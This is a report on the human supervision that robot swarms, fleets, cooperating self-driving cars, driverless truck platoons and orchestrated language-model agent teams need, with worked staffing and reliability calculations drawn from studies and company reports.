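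The operator also has to know what is wrong before stepping in, and it is hard to tell a single robot's condition from how the group moves. The highest workload estimate of the visitors' day came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those flying home had finished their task or been knocked out. The longest stretch of overload, more than three and a half minutes, came during a similar attempt to count the vehicles that were still active and those that needed batteries. The robots' teamwork had made it easy to send out dozens of vehicles, but the commander still had to find out what had happened to them.

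In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can follow individuals in a swarm. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 flocking drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. When the swarm grew by eight or more from one clip to the next, viewers were less accurate than when its size stayed the same. When it shrank by only two, they tended to report a higher workload than when it had already been at the smaller size. A supervisor who loses a few robots may therefore not feel the workload drop straight away. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could report a lost drone in a real swarm. They expect operators to spend most of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the clips did not test.

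### One supervisor underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban sites and caves to find objects such as mobile phones. Only one person per team could interact with the robots, and because radio barely works underground, a robot often had to operate without that person's help. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team led by the University of Colorado Boulder approached the problem.

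The robots shared maps and the places they planned to explore, which let a robot drive straight through passages that another had already mapped. They also relayed one another's messages, so a robot deep in a tunnel could report a find without driving back into radio range. When several robots reported the same kind of object in the same place, software merged the reports so that the supervisor had only one to review.

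The team had planned for very little human involvement. But at the first event, robots sometimes reported the wrong location or type for an object, so the team let the supervisor correct reports before submitting them. It also added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen point. Sometimes manual control was the only way to recover a robot. As the fleet grew, the supervisor's workload "increased substantially", and the team had to redesign the screens to reduce it. According to Ohradzansky and colleagues, other teams relied much more heavily on their supervisor to direct the robots.

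Sharing maps also created a new way for robots to get stuck. If two robots' estimates of their starting positions were slightly inconsistent, the merged map could show a wall across an open corridor. The team found this in testing and changed the software so that a robot used other robots' maps only for places it hadn't seen itself. At the urban event, a starting error put a false wall in front of one robot, but it kept going because it relied on its own sensor data. Without the software change, it would have called for help with a problem it wouldn't have had alone.

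These are engineers' accounts of their own system, and they include no figures for the supervisor's time. They suggest that the one-supervisor rule led teams to automate routine work, and that the supervisor's remaining work was mostly dealing with unusual failures.

### One correction for the whole fleet

Robots can also save human time by sharing what they learn, even if they never meet. Suppose the 60 agents from the earlier example each get stuck at the same kind of doorway, and a person needs two minutes to show an agent the way through. Teaching every agent separately would take 120 minutes, but one demonstration could be enough if the agents share what they learn. A bad lesson would also spread to all of them.

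Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study fleets of this kind. All the robots run the same policy, the program that chooses an action in each situation. When a person takes over a robot, the software records what the person did and uses it to retrain the policy for every robot. Since there are far fewer people than robots, a rule has to decide who gets help:

1. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score.
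2. A person who is already helping a robot stays with it for a set minimum time, and longer if it still has high priority.
3. Anyone who is free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, people first help robots that have failed and can't continue, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots that are likely to fail soon. For an initial period, though, people ignore the failed robots and spend their time teaching, because a robot that still has a poor policy is likely to fail again after a restart.

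They judge each rule by its "return on human effort". With M people and N robots,

return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The reward is the number of tasks the robots complete, and Hoque and colleagues count human time in hundreds of time steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. If 10 people help 100 robots for 200 units of time and the robots complete 4,000 tasks, the return is (10/100) × 4,000/(1 + 200), or about 2. If the robots later need only 100 units of help for the same number of tasks, the return rises to about 4.

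In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the recommended rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In some simulations the return also grew over time, which means the robots' performance increased faster than the total human time.

The 8.8 comes from a comparison with other ways of allocating help, such as choosing robots at random or only restarting those that had failed. The robots shared a policy under all of them. Hoque and colleagues did not test a fleet in which each robot learned alone, so the 8.8 does not measure the saving from sharing itself. The supervisors in the simulations were also trained programs, which never got tired and could switch between robots instantly.

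In a test with real robots, two people helped four robot arms push a block to a target, and the recommended rule did only slightly better than the others. This seems to be partly because people often choose arbitrarily among equally good ways to push the block. A robot that learns from them becomes unsure which push to choose, so the software sends a person to help even when any of the pushes would work.

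Return on human effort can also rise while safety gets worse. In the cube task, the recommended rule had the best return, but the robots dropped the cube more often than under some other rules. The measure leaves out the time people spend watching robots or reviewing their work. It counts a failure only through the tasks it prevents and the help needed to restart the robot. That may be acceptable for a dropped cube, but a self-driving car that fails in traffic can do irreversible harm.

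## Can self-driving cars that cooperate manage with fewer remote supervisors?

The loss formula takes the number of requests for help as given, but self-driving cars that cooperate may prevent some of them. Hickert and colleagues calculated how many requests cooperation could prevent when cars merge onto a highway and a remote supervisor takes control for a single merge. According to MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*, nobody yet supervises cars this way at high speed, so the results are predictions about a hypothetical service.

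### When a supervisor takes over

A merging car needs a supervisor only if it could collide with another car within a set time, called the time horizon. To check this, Hickert and colleagues calculate the farthest each car could travel in that time if it accelerated as hard as possible:

d = vt + at²/2

In this formula, v is the car's speed, a its maximum acceleration and t the time horizon. Suppose the horizon is five seconds and every car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A highway car doing 25 m/s (about 56 mph) could travel 125 + 25 = 150 metres, and a merging car doing 15 m/s could travel 75 + 25 = 100 metres. A supervisor takes over when the merging car is within 100 metres of the merge point and a car in the lane it is joining is within 150 metres of it. If either car is farther away, they can't meet there within five seconds, and the merging car continues by itself.

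The rule flags many merges that would have gone well without help, because drivers seldom accelerate as hard as they can. It still takes much less human time than constant supervision, even with no coordination. An earlier draft of the paper reports simulations in which 18 human-driven cars circled a loop road about 1,200 metres long while other cars merged. In the most favourable settings, the rule required a supervisor less than 20% of the time.

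### Sharing a path and making room

Coordination enters through the cars already on the highway. Hickert and colleagues compare three kinds of automated car:

- unconnected cars, which send no messages, so that the system has to treat them like human-driven cars;
- connected but uncooperative cars, which share the path they plan to take over the next few seconds but don't change it for anybody;
- cooperative cars, which share their path and also make room for a merging car.

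When a connected car shares its planned path, the system has less road to account for. If the car has shared where it will be in five seconds, the system counts only the car's own length, perhaps five metres, instead of all 150 metres it could cover in that time. The system can then identify many merges as harmless, even though the traffic is the same.

A shared path helps only if the connected car keeps to it, and a human driver ahead might brake and force it to slow down. Hickert and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. If the human driver brakes well before the merge point, the connected car behind is also far from it. If the human driver is just short of the merge point, their car has already triggered a supervisor. If the human driver passes the merge point without triggering a supervisor and then brakes hard, the merging car must still have been too far away to reach that point,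 so the connected car has the full time horizon to react.

On a single-lane road, a cooperative car that slows down before the merge point to make room also holds back every car behind it. The human drivers among them can no longer reach the merge point, however hard they accelerate.

To see how much this helps, treat the highway as a loop of length 1 with cars at random positions, and let d be the fraction of the loop that a human-driven car could cover within the time horizon. With no cooperative cars, the chance that this car could reach the merge point is simply d. Now add S cooperative cars. A human-driven car at distance h from the merge point is a threat only if h is at most d and no cooperative car is in between. Each cooperative car is farther away than h with probability 1 − h, so all S of them are farther away with probability (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over all distances from 0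 to d gives the chance that the human-driven car is a threat:

∫₀ᵈ (1 − h)^S dh = (1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) / (S + 1)

With d = 0.1, five cooperative cars reduce the chance from 0.100 to 0.078, and 15 reduce it to about 0.051. The benefit depends heavily on d. With d = 0.01, five cooperative cars reduce the chance by only 2.5%, because such a short stretch of road seldom contains one.

Hickert and colleagues also consider traffic in which human drivers bunch up behind cooperative cars, as they would behind any slow vehicle. With d = 0.1, five cooperative cars reduce the chance by 44% and 15 by 68%, compared with 22% and 49% when positions are random. The researchers expect real traffic to fall between these two cases.

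These probabilities are for one human-driven car, but a merge needs a supervisor if any car on the road is a threat. Suppose the loop has 15 cars, each with d = 0.1. If all are human-driven or unconnected, the chance that at least one could reach the merge point is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If five of them share their paths, only the other 10 could be threats (ignoring the few metres that each connected car occupies), and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the five also make room, a supervisor is needed only when the nearest car is both within range and human-driven, and the chance of that is 79% × 10/15, or 53%. In this example, sharing paths and making room reduce the need for a supervisor by about the same amount.

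### Why more automated cars can need fewer supervisors

As automated cars become more common, more of the merging cars may need a supervisor. But there are also fewer human drivers on the highway to make those merges dangerous. Suppose automated cars make up the same share of the 15 cars on the loop and of the cars that want to join it. Out of every 100 merging cars, the number that would need a supervisor is:

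| Share of cars that are automated | Unconnected | Connected, uncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 40% | 32 | 25 | 19 |
| 60% | 48 | 28 | 19 |
| 80% | 64 | 22 | 13 |
| 100% | 79 | 0 | 0 |

Automated cars that aren't connected need more supervision with every car added. Cooperative cars need it only when one meets a human driver, so their need peaks when half of all cars are automated and then falls, reaching zero when all are. Estimates of zero are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that cars always know their own paths and that a cooperative car can always slow down in time, which it can't do when it is moments from the merge point.

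Hickert and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Supervision is hardest when human-driven and automated cars are about equally common, and cooperation makes the difficulty peak at a lower level of adoption. After that peak, adding automated cars makes the supervisors' job easier.

The study found that if 30% of the cars on a road network are automated and those cars cooperate, supervisors can cover 99.9999% of the merges that need them. According to MIT News, this takes one supervisor for every 47 automated cars. If the cars don't cooperate, the same team covers just over 90%.

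Cooperation can reduce missed merges from almost one in ten to one in a million by cutting the supervisors' work by only a little more than half, because in a large team the failure rate is extremely sensitive to the load. With 45 supervisors, a number Hickert and colleagues use in one of their examples, the Erlang loss formula gives a failure rate of about 10% when the offered load is 44, and less than one in a million when it is 20.

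The effect is smaller in a small team, but still large. In the 60-agent example, five supervisors miss 3.7% of requests. If cooperation prevents half of the requests, the offered load falls from 2 to 1.

| Requests per hour | Supervisors | Requests that find nobody free | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.5% | 0.46 |
| 30 | 3 | 6.3% | 1.9 |

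With the same five supervisors, failures fall from one every 27 minutes to one every 11 hours. The organisation could instead employ fewer supervisors. It would need four to keep the share of missed requests below 3.7%, or three if it judged by the number of failures per hour, which is a closer measure of the harm done.

All of this assumes that the remaining requests are no harder than the ones cooperation prevents. If cooperation prevents only the easy ones and the other 30 take four minutes each instead of two, the offered load is still 2, and five supervisors again miss 3.7% of requests.

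### A day of traffic in California

The loop-road model leaves out rush hours, extra lanes and the layout of real highways. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) include all three in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They used road-sensor counts to reconstruct the traffic of one Wednesday in August 2018 on the interstates of Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties, which have 1,097 merge points. They then simulated that day with 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars automated, and counted the merges that would need a supervisor under a five-second horizon.

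Adding up their averages for the three counties gives the number of supervisors who would be busy at a typical moment:

| Who gets a supervisor | 25% automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated car, all the time | 6,200 | 12,431 | 18,598 |
| Every automated car that is merging | 37 | 72 | 107 |
| Only merges where another car could reach the merge point | 21.0 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
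| The same, and cars share their paths | 18.1 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| The same, and cars also make room | 17.7 | 28.2 | 30.5 |

By far the largest saving comes from supervising only merges instead of whole trips, which requires no coordination among the cars. The study's estimate that the number of supervisors could fall by more than 99% mostly reflects this change. It also assumes that the cars can handle everything else on the highway by themselves.

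Coordination still roughly halves the remaining work when 75% of cars are automated, and nearly all of that comes from sharing paths. Making room lowers the average only from 32.9 to 30.5. The earlier draft by Hickert and colleagues had instead reported a larger benefit from cars that shared no paths. In its simulations, between one and five of the 32 cars on a single-lane loop learned by trial and error to drive fast without triggering the merging car's supervisor. They reduced supervision by at least 10% more than the same number of connected cars that shared their paths.

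The difference probably comes from how cooperative cars make room in each simulation. On a single-lane road, a cooperative car makes room by holding back the human drivers behind it. In the California simulation, it moves to the next lane if there is space, so the human driver behind it can continue towards the merge point. Moving the car also lowers the calculated risk very little, because a connected car that has shared its path already counts for only its own length. If this explanation is right, cooperative driving saves much supervision only where it restrains human drivers, and on a highway with several lanes they can often drive around the cooperative car.

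Adding automated cars also didn't reduce the total number of supervisors, although it can in the loop-road model. Tripling the number of cooperative cars raised the average number of busy supervisors from 17.7 to 30.5, but the number of cars on the road per busy supervisor also rose, from 350 to about 610. For unconnected cars, that ratio stayed just below 300 at every level of adoption.

Averages also understate the staff required. With 25% of cars automated and cooperative, Los Angeles County had seven busy supervisors on average but needed 25 at the peak. If requests arrived independently at a steady rate, a team averaging seven busy supervisors would hardly ever need 25, so applying the loss formula to a whole day's average gives misleading results. Hickert, Yan and Wu therefore use rates from the busiest hour to estimate reliability.

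Making room had a larger but less consistent effect on these peaks. In Los Angeles County, with 75% of cars automated, sharing paths lowered the peak from 67 supervisors to 49, and making room lowered it to 38. In San Bernardino County, with 50% automated, making room raised the peak from 27 to 33. Each peak is a single moment in one simulated day, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Hickert, Yan and Wu suggest that cooperation helps less on sparsely used highways. It also slowed traffic there, though never by much more than 3%.

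### Finding out who will cooperate

Both models assume that messages arrive on time and that cars know which of their neighbours can receive them. Liu, Jahedinia and Mu (2024), in *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging*, dropped the second assumption. They altered recorded paths of real merging cars to create dangerous situations, then simulated connected cars that first had to identify one another. The cars still merged safely, but they started to cooperate later and had less room to do so. They also used more fuel and changed speed more. Liu and colleagues didn't count supervisors, but if a car makes room late, the merging car could easily have called a supervisor already.

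Human drivers remain the main source of uncertainty. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025), a study of merging and crossing in cities that also tests its methods only in simulation, notes that other drivers' turns and the gaps they will accept are unknown and beyond the system's control. The loop-road model deals with this by assuming the worst about every human driver's speed, but it assumes that cars are spread randomly along the road. It therefore excludes highways where traffic regularly backs up at the merge point, a common place for congestion.

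Automated cars from different companies may not cooperate either. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of a standoff between three robotaxis, one each from Zoox, Waymo and Tesla. Herger attributes the standoff to companies training their cars to cope with the erratic behaviour of human drivers, when other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. If each company's cars shared their paths only with one another, a city with a high share of automated cars could still get little of the benefit in the tables above.

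### Taking over in five seconds

A free supervisor still has to take control in time. Hickert, Yan and Wu justify their five-second horizon with a review of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, in which more than 80% of the average takeover times were below five seconds. They also cite the robotaxi company Cruise, whose remote staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds.

Neither figure is conclusive, because answering a request is only the first step towards controlling a car, and many drivers may take longer than five seconds even when the average is lower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, puts the typical average at 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening around them. *Regaining situational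 awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the British government's website, says that gaining this understanding takes 3 to 20 seconds.

Those drivers were sitting in the car, whereas a remote supervisor starts with no knowledge of the road and has to learn about it from a screen. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out that a video feed shows a limited view and makes distances harder to judge. They asked 10 people to watch clips of driving and describe what was happening and what might happen next, but they didn't ask anybody to take control, so the size of the disadvantage is still unknown. Better warning might help. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes that cars send short messages, which software would use to tell operators which vehicles are likely to need attention and what each one plans to do.

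With a longer time horizon, supervisors would have more time, but the system would also call them more often. Over an eight-second horizon, the highway car in the first example could travel 264 metres instead of 150, so the system would have to watch a much longer stretch of road.

Late takeovers could easily outweigh the gains from better coverage. If supervisors took over too late in 1% of merges, there would be 10,000 times as many failures as with a team that misses one merge in a million. Cooperation would still help by reducing the number of merges that need a supervisor, but the 99.9999% figure would be a very poor measure of safety.

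When no supervisor is free to handle a flagged merge, the car attempts it by itself and will usually succeed, so most missed merges don't end in a crash. If cars on their own mishandled one flagged merge in 1,000 and the supervisors missed 10% of flagged merges, one in 10,000 would go wrong for lack of a supervisor. But if supervisors mishandled more than one in 1,000 of the merges they handled, the cars would be safer without them.

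## Does platooning let one driver oversee several trucks?

Trucks in a platoon stay together for most of a journey, whereas cars that cooperate at a merge separate after a few seconds. The person who supervises the platoon can ride in the first truck. If four driverless trucks follow a truck with a driver, one person moves five loads. How much human work this saves depends on how well the driverless trucks drive by themselves and on who helps them when they can't.

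### How the trucks keep together

A computer in the lead truck sends the truck's speed and braking to the followers by radio many times a second. Each follower also measures the gap ahead with radar and cameras, and software controls its accelerator, brakes and steering. *Platooning is positive for traffic, the environment and the wallet*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes trucks that follow 0.3 seconds behind one another, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h.

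KargoBot, a Chinese company whose platoons haul coal and ash in Inner Mongolia, leaves more room between trucks. According to 光锥智能's *人类司机不够，无人重卡来凑* (2026), KargoBot's trucks usually keep a little less than 20 metres apart, and a follower responds about 0.4 seconds after the leader, compared with 1.5 seconds for a human driver. At 80 km/h, the follower travels about 9 metres before it starts to brake, while a human driver would travel 33. If both trucks then brake equally hard, about 11 metres remain between them.

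Loaded trucks don't all brake equally hard, though. If the leader slows at 5 m/s² and the follower manages only 4.5, the follower needs another 5.5 metres to stop. A gap of 20 metres is still enough, but at that speed a gap of 10 metres, the shortest KargoBot considers safe, would end in a collision. The trucks presumably drive that close only at lower speeds.

If all four followers receive the leader's message directly, they can all start to brake 0.4 seconds after the leader. If each truck reacted only to the one in front, with the same 0.4-second delay, the fourth follower would start to brake 1.6 seconds after the leader.

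Small changes of speed can also grow as they pass down the line. A follower that reacts late to a closing gap has to brake harder than the truck ahead did, and the next follower has to brake harder still. Engineers call a platoon string stable if a disturbance does not grow from truck to truck. Suppose a truck's speed swings above and below its cruising speed by an amount A, and number the trucks from the front, with the leader as 0. The gain between successive trucks is

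g = Aᵢ / Aᵢ₋₁

and the platoon is string stable if g is at most 1 for swings of every frequency. The condition has to cover every frequency because software that smooths out quick jolts may still amplify slow surges. If the gain is the same all the way down, the swing of follower n is gⁿ times the leader's. When the leader's speed swings by 10 km/h, the followers' speeds swing by:

| Gain | Follower 1 | Follower 2 | Follower 3 | Follower 4 |
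|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 km/h | 8.1 km/h | 7.3 km/h | 6.6 km/h |
| 1.1 | 11.0 km/h | 12.1 km/h | 13.3 km/h | 14.6 km/h |

With a gain of 1.1, the tenth follower's speed would swing by 26 km/h. The driver in front would not feel this, because the disturbance travels backwards. Longer gaps make it easier to keep the gain below 1, but they take up more road and leave more room for cars to cut in.

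### Earlier trials kept their drivers

Early platoons were mainly meant to save fuel, since a truck close behind another meets less air resistance. In the European project Chauffeur, two linked trucks driving 10 metres apart on a level test track used 21% less fuel, according to *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023). Germany's KONVOI project then studied platoons of four trucks in motorway traffic.

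People also hoped platooning would save labour. *Is Platooning Still in Play?*, from the North American freight-efficiency group NACFE, describes the idea that one driver could move two to ten trucks. In practice, most of the drivers stayed. The American startup Peloton sold a system that controlled the second truck's speed and brakes, but a driver still had to steer it. When Peloton announced a version without that driver, it was testing the system only on closed tracks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *One Driver Steers Two Trucks With Peloton's Autonomous Follow System*.

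The EU's ENSEMBLE project got trucks of different makes to platoon together, but in the version it demonstrated on public roads, every truck had a driver who remained responsible for it. Japan went further in a 2021 trial on the Shin-Tomei expressway, where three trucks platooned with nobody in the driver's seat of either following truck, although safety staff still rode in the passenger seats.

If every truck has somebody on board, a platoon saves fuel but very little labour. Trans.info's *One driver, five trucks* reports that platoons in real traffic saved less fuel than manufacturers had expected and were hard to keep stable, and that Daimler Truck turned to trucks that drive alone.

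Armies have another reason to want fewer drivers, since convoys get attacked. Kratos' *M-PAK Leader/Follower System* describes a product in which up to four vehicles repeat what the leader did at each point along its path. The followers need no information about their surroundings, so the safety of all five vehicles depends on the driver in front. However, Juling's *Truck Platooning*, a study of the idea's prospects for European armies, notes that most arrangements still have a driver on board.

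### Permits, tests and projections

The Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai and the truck maker SANY have designed a "1+4" platoon, in which a person drives the lead truck and four driverless trucks follow. What the authorities have allowed, what the trucks have done and what the company expects are separate matters.

In January 2025, Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025) reported that Pony.ai had permission to test driverless trucks following a staffed one on an expressway between Beijing and Tianjin. By April 2026, the company had permits for two expressways on that route, with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody in the trucks behind it, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). That announcement doesn't give the number of following trucks. An earlier permit in Guangzhou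 covered five trucks, but IoT World Today's *Pony.Ai's Self-Driving Trucks Approved for Convoy Tests in China* noted that the company's pictures showed only three driving together.

A permit for "driverless" trucks may still require people in them. Gasgoo's *KargoBot greenlighted for truck platooning test with driverless follow vehicles in Beijing* (2025) describes an approval for following trucks that drove themselves with safety staff on board, which saves no labour. Minnesota requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat of every truck and allows at most three trucks in a platoon, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning*, so one driver could not legally take five trucks through that state.

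Pony.ai's newest heavy trucks can drive alone or in platoons, and by November 2026 they were in mass production. In its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (小马智行, 2026), the company reports that it is deploying them at the ports of Jiangmen and Mawan and plans regular commercial service there. The part about trucks doesn't mention platoons, so the 1+4 system still appears to be at the trial stage.

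KargoBot has gone further with shorter platoons. In May 2025, it received a permit for a commercial pilot with driverless followers in the city of Ordos. *无人货卡公司也要学物流的生意经* (周, 2026), a September 2026 report from the site, found the platoons in regular service. They commonly consisted of two trucks, one with a driver and one without, although a leader may take up to five followers. Permits generally don't carry over between Chinese provinces, so operating in a new region can require a new application.

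The number of trucks running is less clear. In September the company put its fleet at nearly 100. In November its chief executive, Wei Junqing, said in 网易's interview *对话韦峻青* (2026) that some routes had one or two hundred driverless trucks running every day. Either the fleet grew very quickly or the two figures count different things.

The best-known figure for the 1+4 system is Pony.ai's projection, in *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025), that it will cut the cost of freight per kilometre by 29%. The company also expects profit margin to rise by 195%, and it bases both figures on "current trial scenarios". Savings on drivers' wages alone probably can't explain the 29% cut. 刘 (2026), in *从“一台台训练”到近百台运营，卡尔动力*, reports Wei's estimate that drivers account for about 20% of the cost of ordinary road freight in China. Replacing five drivers with one saves four-fifths of that,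 or 16% of the total, before the company pays for any sensors or remote staff. Wages would have to make up about 36% of costs for this saving to reach 29%. They may be a larger share of costs on Pony.ai's routes, or the company may be counting energy savings and gains from longer working hours.

If prices stay the same, the projected 29% cut in costs would nearly triple the margin, as also projected, only if ordinary freight now has a margin of about 13%. But KargoBot's chief operating officer puts the industry's gross margin close to zero.

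KargoBot reports that its platoons improve gross margin by 10% to 18%, measured in operation after depreciation, repairs and insurance. Although this is the company's own figure, it is more believable because Wei's estimate of wages implies savings of a similar size, from 10% of costs with one driver for two trucks to almost 17% with one driver for six.

### Counting everybody

One driver for five trucks is 0.2 drivers per truck, or 80% fewer than one driver for each truck. That figure excludes the human work of answering the following trucks' calls for help, checking them at the depot, forming and splitting the platoon, and fetching any truck that gets stranded.

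Suppose a company has one remote worker for every 40 trucks on the road. Depot staff spend 15 minutes on each follower at each end of the trip. On one trip in 50 a follower gets stranded, and recovering it takes five hours of work. For a platoon of five, the number of people at work per truck on the road is then:

| | Four-hour trip | 90-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Remote staff | 0.03 | 0.03 |
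| Depot staff | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The saving falls from 80% to 65% on the longer trip and 45% on the shorter one. These inputs are invented, and a well-run depot might need far less than 15 minutes. But depot work takes the same time however far the trucks go, so it reduces the saving more on short routes. Journalists rode with KargoBot in September on a route of about 100 kilometres, which took an hour and a half.

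The trucks in a platoon also have to wait for each other, whereas a truck with its own driver could leave as soon as it was ready. KargoBot's trucks load and weigh in one after another. If loading takes 10 minutes, the first of five trucks waits 40 minutes for the last, and the average wait is 20 minutes.

A platoon of five also needs five loads going the same way at about the same time. 周 reports that KargoBot looked at the route from Guangzhou to Suzhou and found that even a leading logistics company might send only two or three trucks a day in each direction. Some routes from coal mines to power stations in Inner Mongolia need about 400. Platooning makes sense on those routes, but the savings there are weak evidence of what it would save on ordinary freight.

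### When the platoon breaks up

A car can easily enter a 20-metre gap. The truck behind it has to drop back to a safe distance, and so do the trucks behind that one. Suppose the follower ends up 200 metres behind the leader and can drive 5 km/h faster. It needs almost two and a half minutes to catch up, even if the car leaves straight away. The leader can slow down instead, but that delays the whole platoon. A traffic light can also divide the platoon, leaving the rear trucks with no truck directly ahead to follow.

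If the radio fails, KargoBot's followers increase their distance and raise an alarm. At 80 km/h, a two-second gap is 44 metres, so the four gaps in a 1+4 platoon would grow from 80 metres in total to 178. The longer gaps give the followers time to react using their own sensors, but they reduce the fuel saving and let more cars cut in. The company reports no radio failures in a million kilometres. The trucks communicate directly with each other because mobile coverage in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang is poor. Poor coverage also makes it harder for a remote worker to step in.

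Followers can also copy the leader's mistakes. If the driver of a Kratos convoy hits a pothole, the design gives the vehicles behind no way to detect it. Even a perfect leader can't protect them from hazards that appear after it has passed, such as a person stepping between two trucks. KargoBot's followers use the leader's path as evidence that a truck can get through, but make their own driving decisions. If the leader jolts in a hole, they can detect the jolt and drive around the hole. Two backup systems, which use different training data or non-AI methods, check the main system's planned path and can plan a safe stop.

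This makes the followers safer, but it also changes why the platoon needs fewer drivers. A truck that can avoid the leader's mistakes, cope with a car in the gap and find a safe place to stop can already do most of what driving alone requires. The leader adds a tested path and a longer view of the road, up to 700 metres according to the company. A trial comparing these platoons with human-driven trucks would therefore overstate the benefit of teamwork, because much of the saving comes from each truck's own driving software.

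The lead driver can do little about most of these problems while driving. Five 17-metre trucks spaced 20 metres apart form a line 165 metres long, and the mirrors show mostly the first follower, so the driver has to learn about the others from screens and alarms. KargoBot's lead drivers also have to watch the driver assistance system in their own truck. In Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft experiment, most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed, even though they were not also driving.

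Finally, every follower depends on the lead truck and its driver. Suppose each truck breaks down on one trip in 100. If five trucks make 100 trips each, travelling separately, about five trucks will be stopped by breakdowns. In a platoon, the leader's one breakdown stops all five trucks, and the followers' four breakdowns stop one truck each, for a total of about nine. If the driver has to stay with a broken follower, every breakdown stops the whole platoon, and the total rises to about 25. The company can avoid some of these stops by sending a replacement leader, which requires spare drivers, or by letting the followers continue alone, which requires trucks that can manage without a driver.

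### If the leader isn't needed

Other companies are trying to do without the lead driver. Kodiak, an American developer, is preparing trucks to drive alone on the highway between Dallas and Houston. *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, September 2026) reported that the trucks were completing the run without the safety observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On 1 December, Kodiak was still approaching its driverless highway debut, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026). Driverless trucks already work alone in Chinese mines and ports, where there is little or no public traffic.

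In a platoon of five trucks, one lead driver adds 12 minutes of human time per truck for every hour of driving. Trucks that travel alone therefore need less labour if each takes less than 12 minutes more of other people's time per hour than a truck in a platoon. In the earlier example, five supervisors oversaw 60 agents that each needed two minutes of help an hour, and missed 3.7% of requests. Sixty trucks in platoons of five need 12 lead drivers as well as remote staff, while 60 trucks travelling alone would need only five supervisors if they needed as little help as those agents.

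But a remote supervisor can't do everything a lead driver does. Wei's examples are paying tolls by scanning a code, collecting receipts, dealing with police who check the load, and cooling the brakes with water. KargoBot tried trucks that drove alone, and Wei concluded that they could work in a demonstration but not in daily operation. A lead driver is also nearby when a follower stops where there is no phone signal.

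The lead driver's job may well be temporary. Electronic tolls and roadside crews could take over many of the driver's chores, and KargoBot is developing trucks that drive alone and others with no cab at all. Wei rejects the view that platoons themselves are a stopgap until trucks can drive alone, and the company expects platoons to remain in use because trucks that drive close together use less energy. Trucks could join a platoon for part of a journey and leave at different exits, with no driver in the lead truck.

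## Do teams of language-model agents need less human attention than separate agents?

A truck platoon still has a person as its leader, but a team of language-model agents can be led by another agent, the orchestrator. The person then deals with one agent instead of several, which probably saves a good deal of explaining and watching. Whether it saves time overall depends largely on how long the person needs to check the work, and the main experiments left out this checking.

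### One job, two arrangements

Suppose an online shop needs six changes to its software: a cart page, a checkout that requires a login, a record of the products each customer looks at, recommendations based on that record, a profile page and a way to change passwords. The cart and the checkout use the same file, so two agents that edit it at once may make conflicting changes. The recommendations can't work until the record exists. Somebody also has to decide policy questions, such as whether customers can see what their friends bought.

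A developer with six changes to make could open three sessions of a coding agent, give each session one change, and hand out the remaining three as sessions finish. Or the developer could describe all six changes to an orchestrator, which starts the other agents itself.

| Job | Separate agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | The developer decides which changes can run at the same time and instructs each agent | The orchestrator makes the plan, and the developer may check it |
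| Resolving conflicts | The developer keeps the cart and checkout apart, or reconciles the two versions later | The orchestrator gives each agent its own files and merges the results |
| Answering questions | Every agent asks the developer | Agents ask the orchestrator, which passes on what it can't answer |
| Noticing stuck agents | The developer looks through the windows | The orchestrator restarts the agent or reassigns its work |
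| Checking the result | The developer tests and reviews each change | The orchestrator runs tests, and the developer reviews the combined result |

The last column describes an orchestrator that does its job well. At least one orchestrator has divided work much like this without being told to. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The project's orchestrator sorted the remaining work and gave separate groups of files to three to five agents at a time. It then merged their work and rebuilt the whole project to check that everything fitted together. For difficult proofs, it first sent an agent to study the problem and then gave the findings to an agent that wrote the proof.

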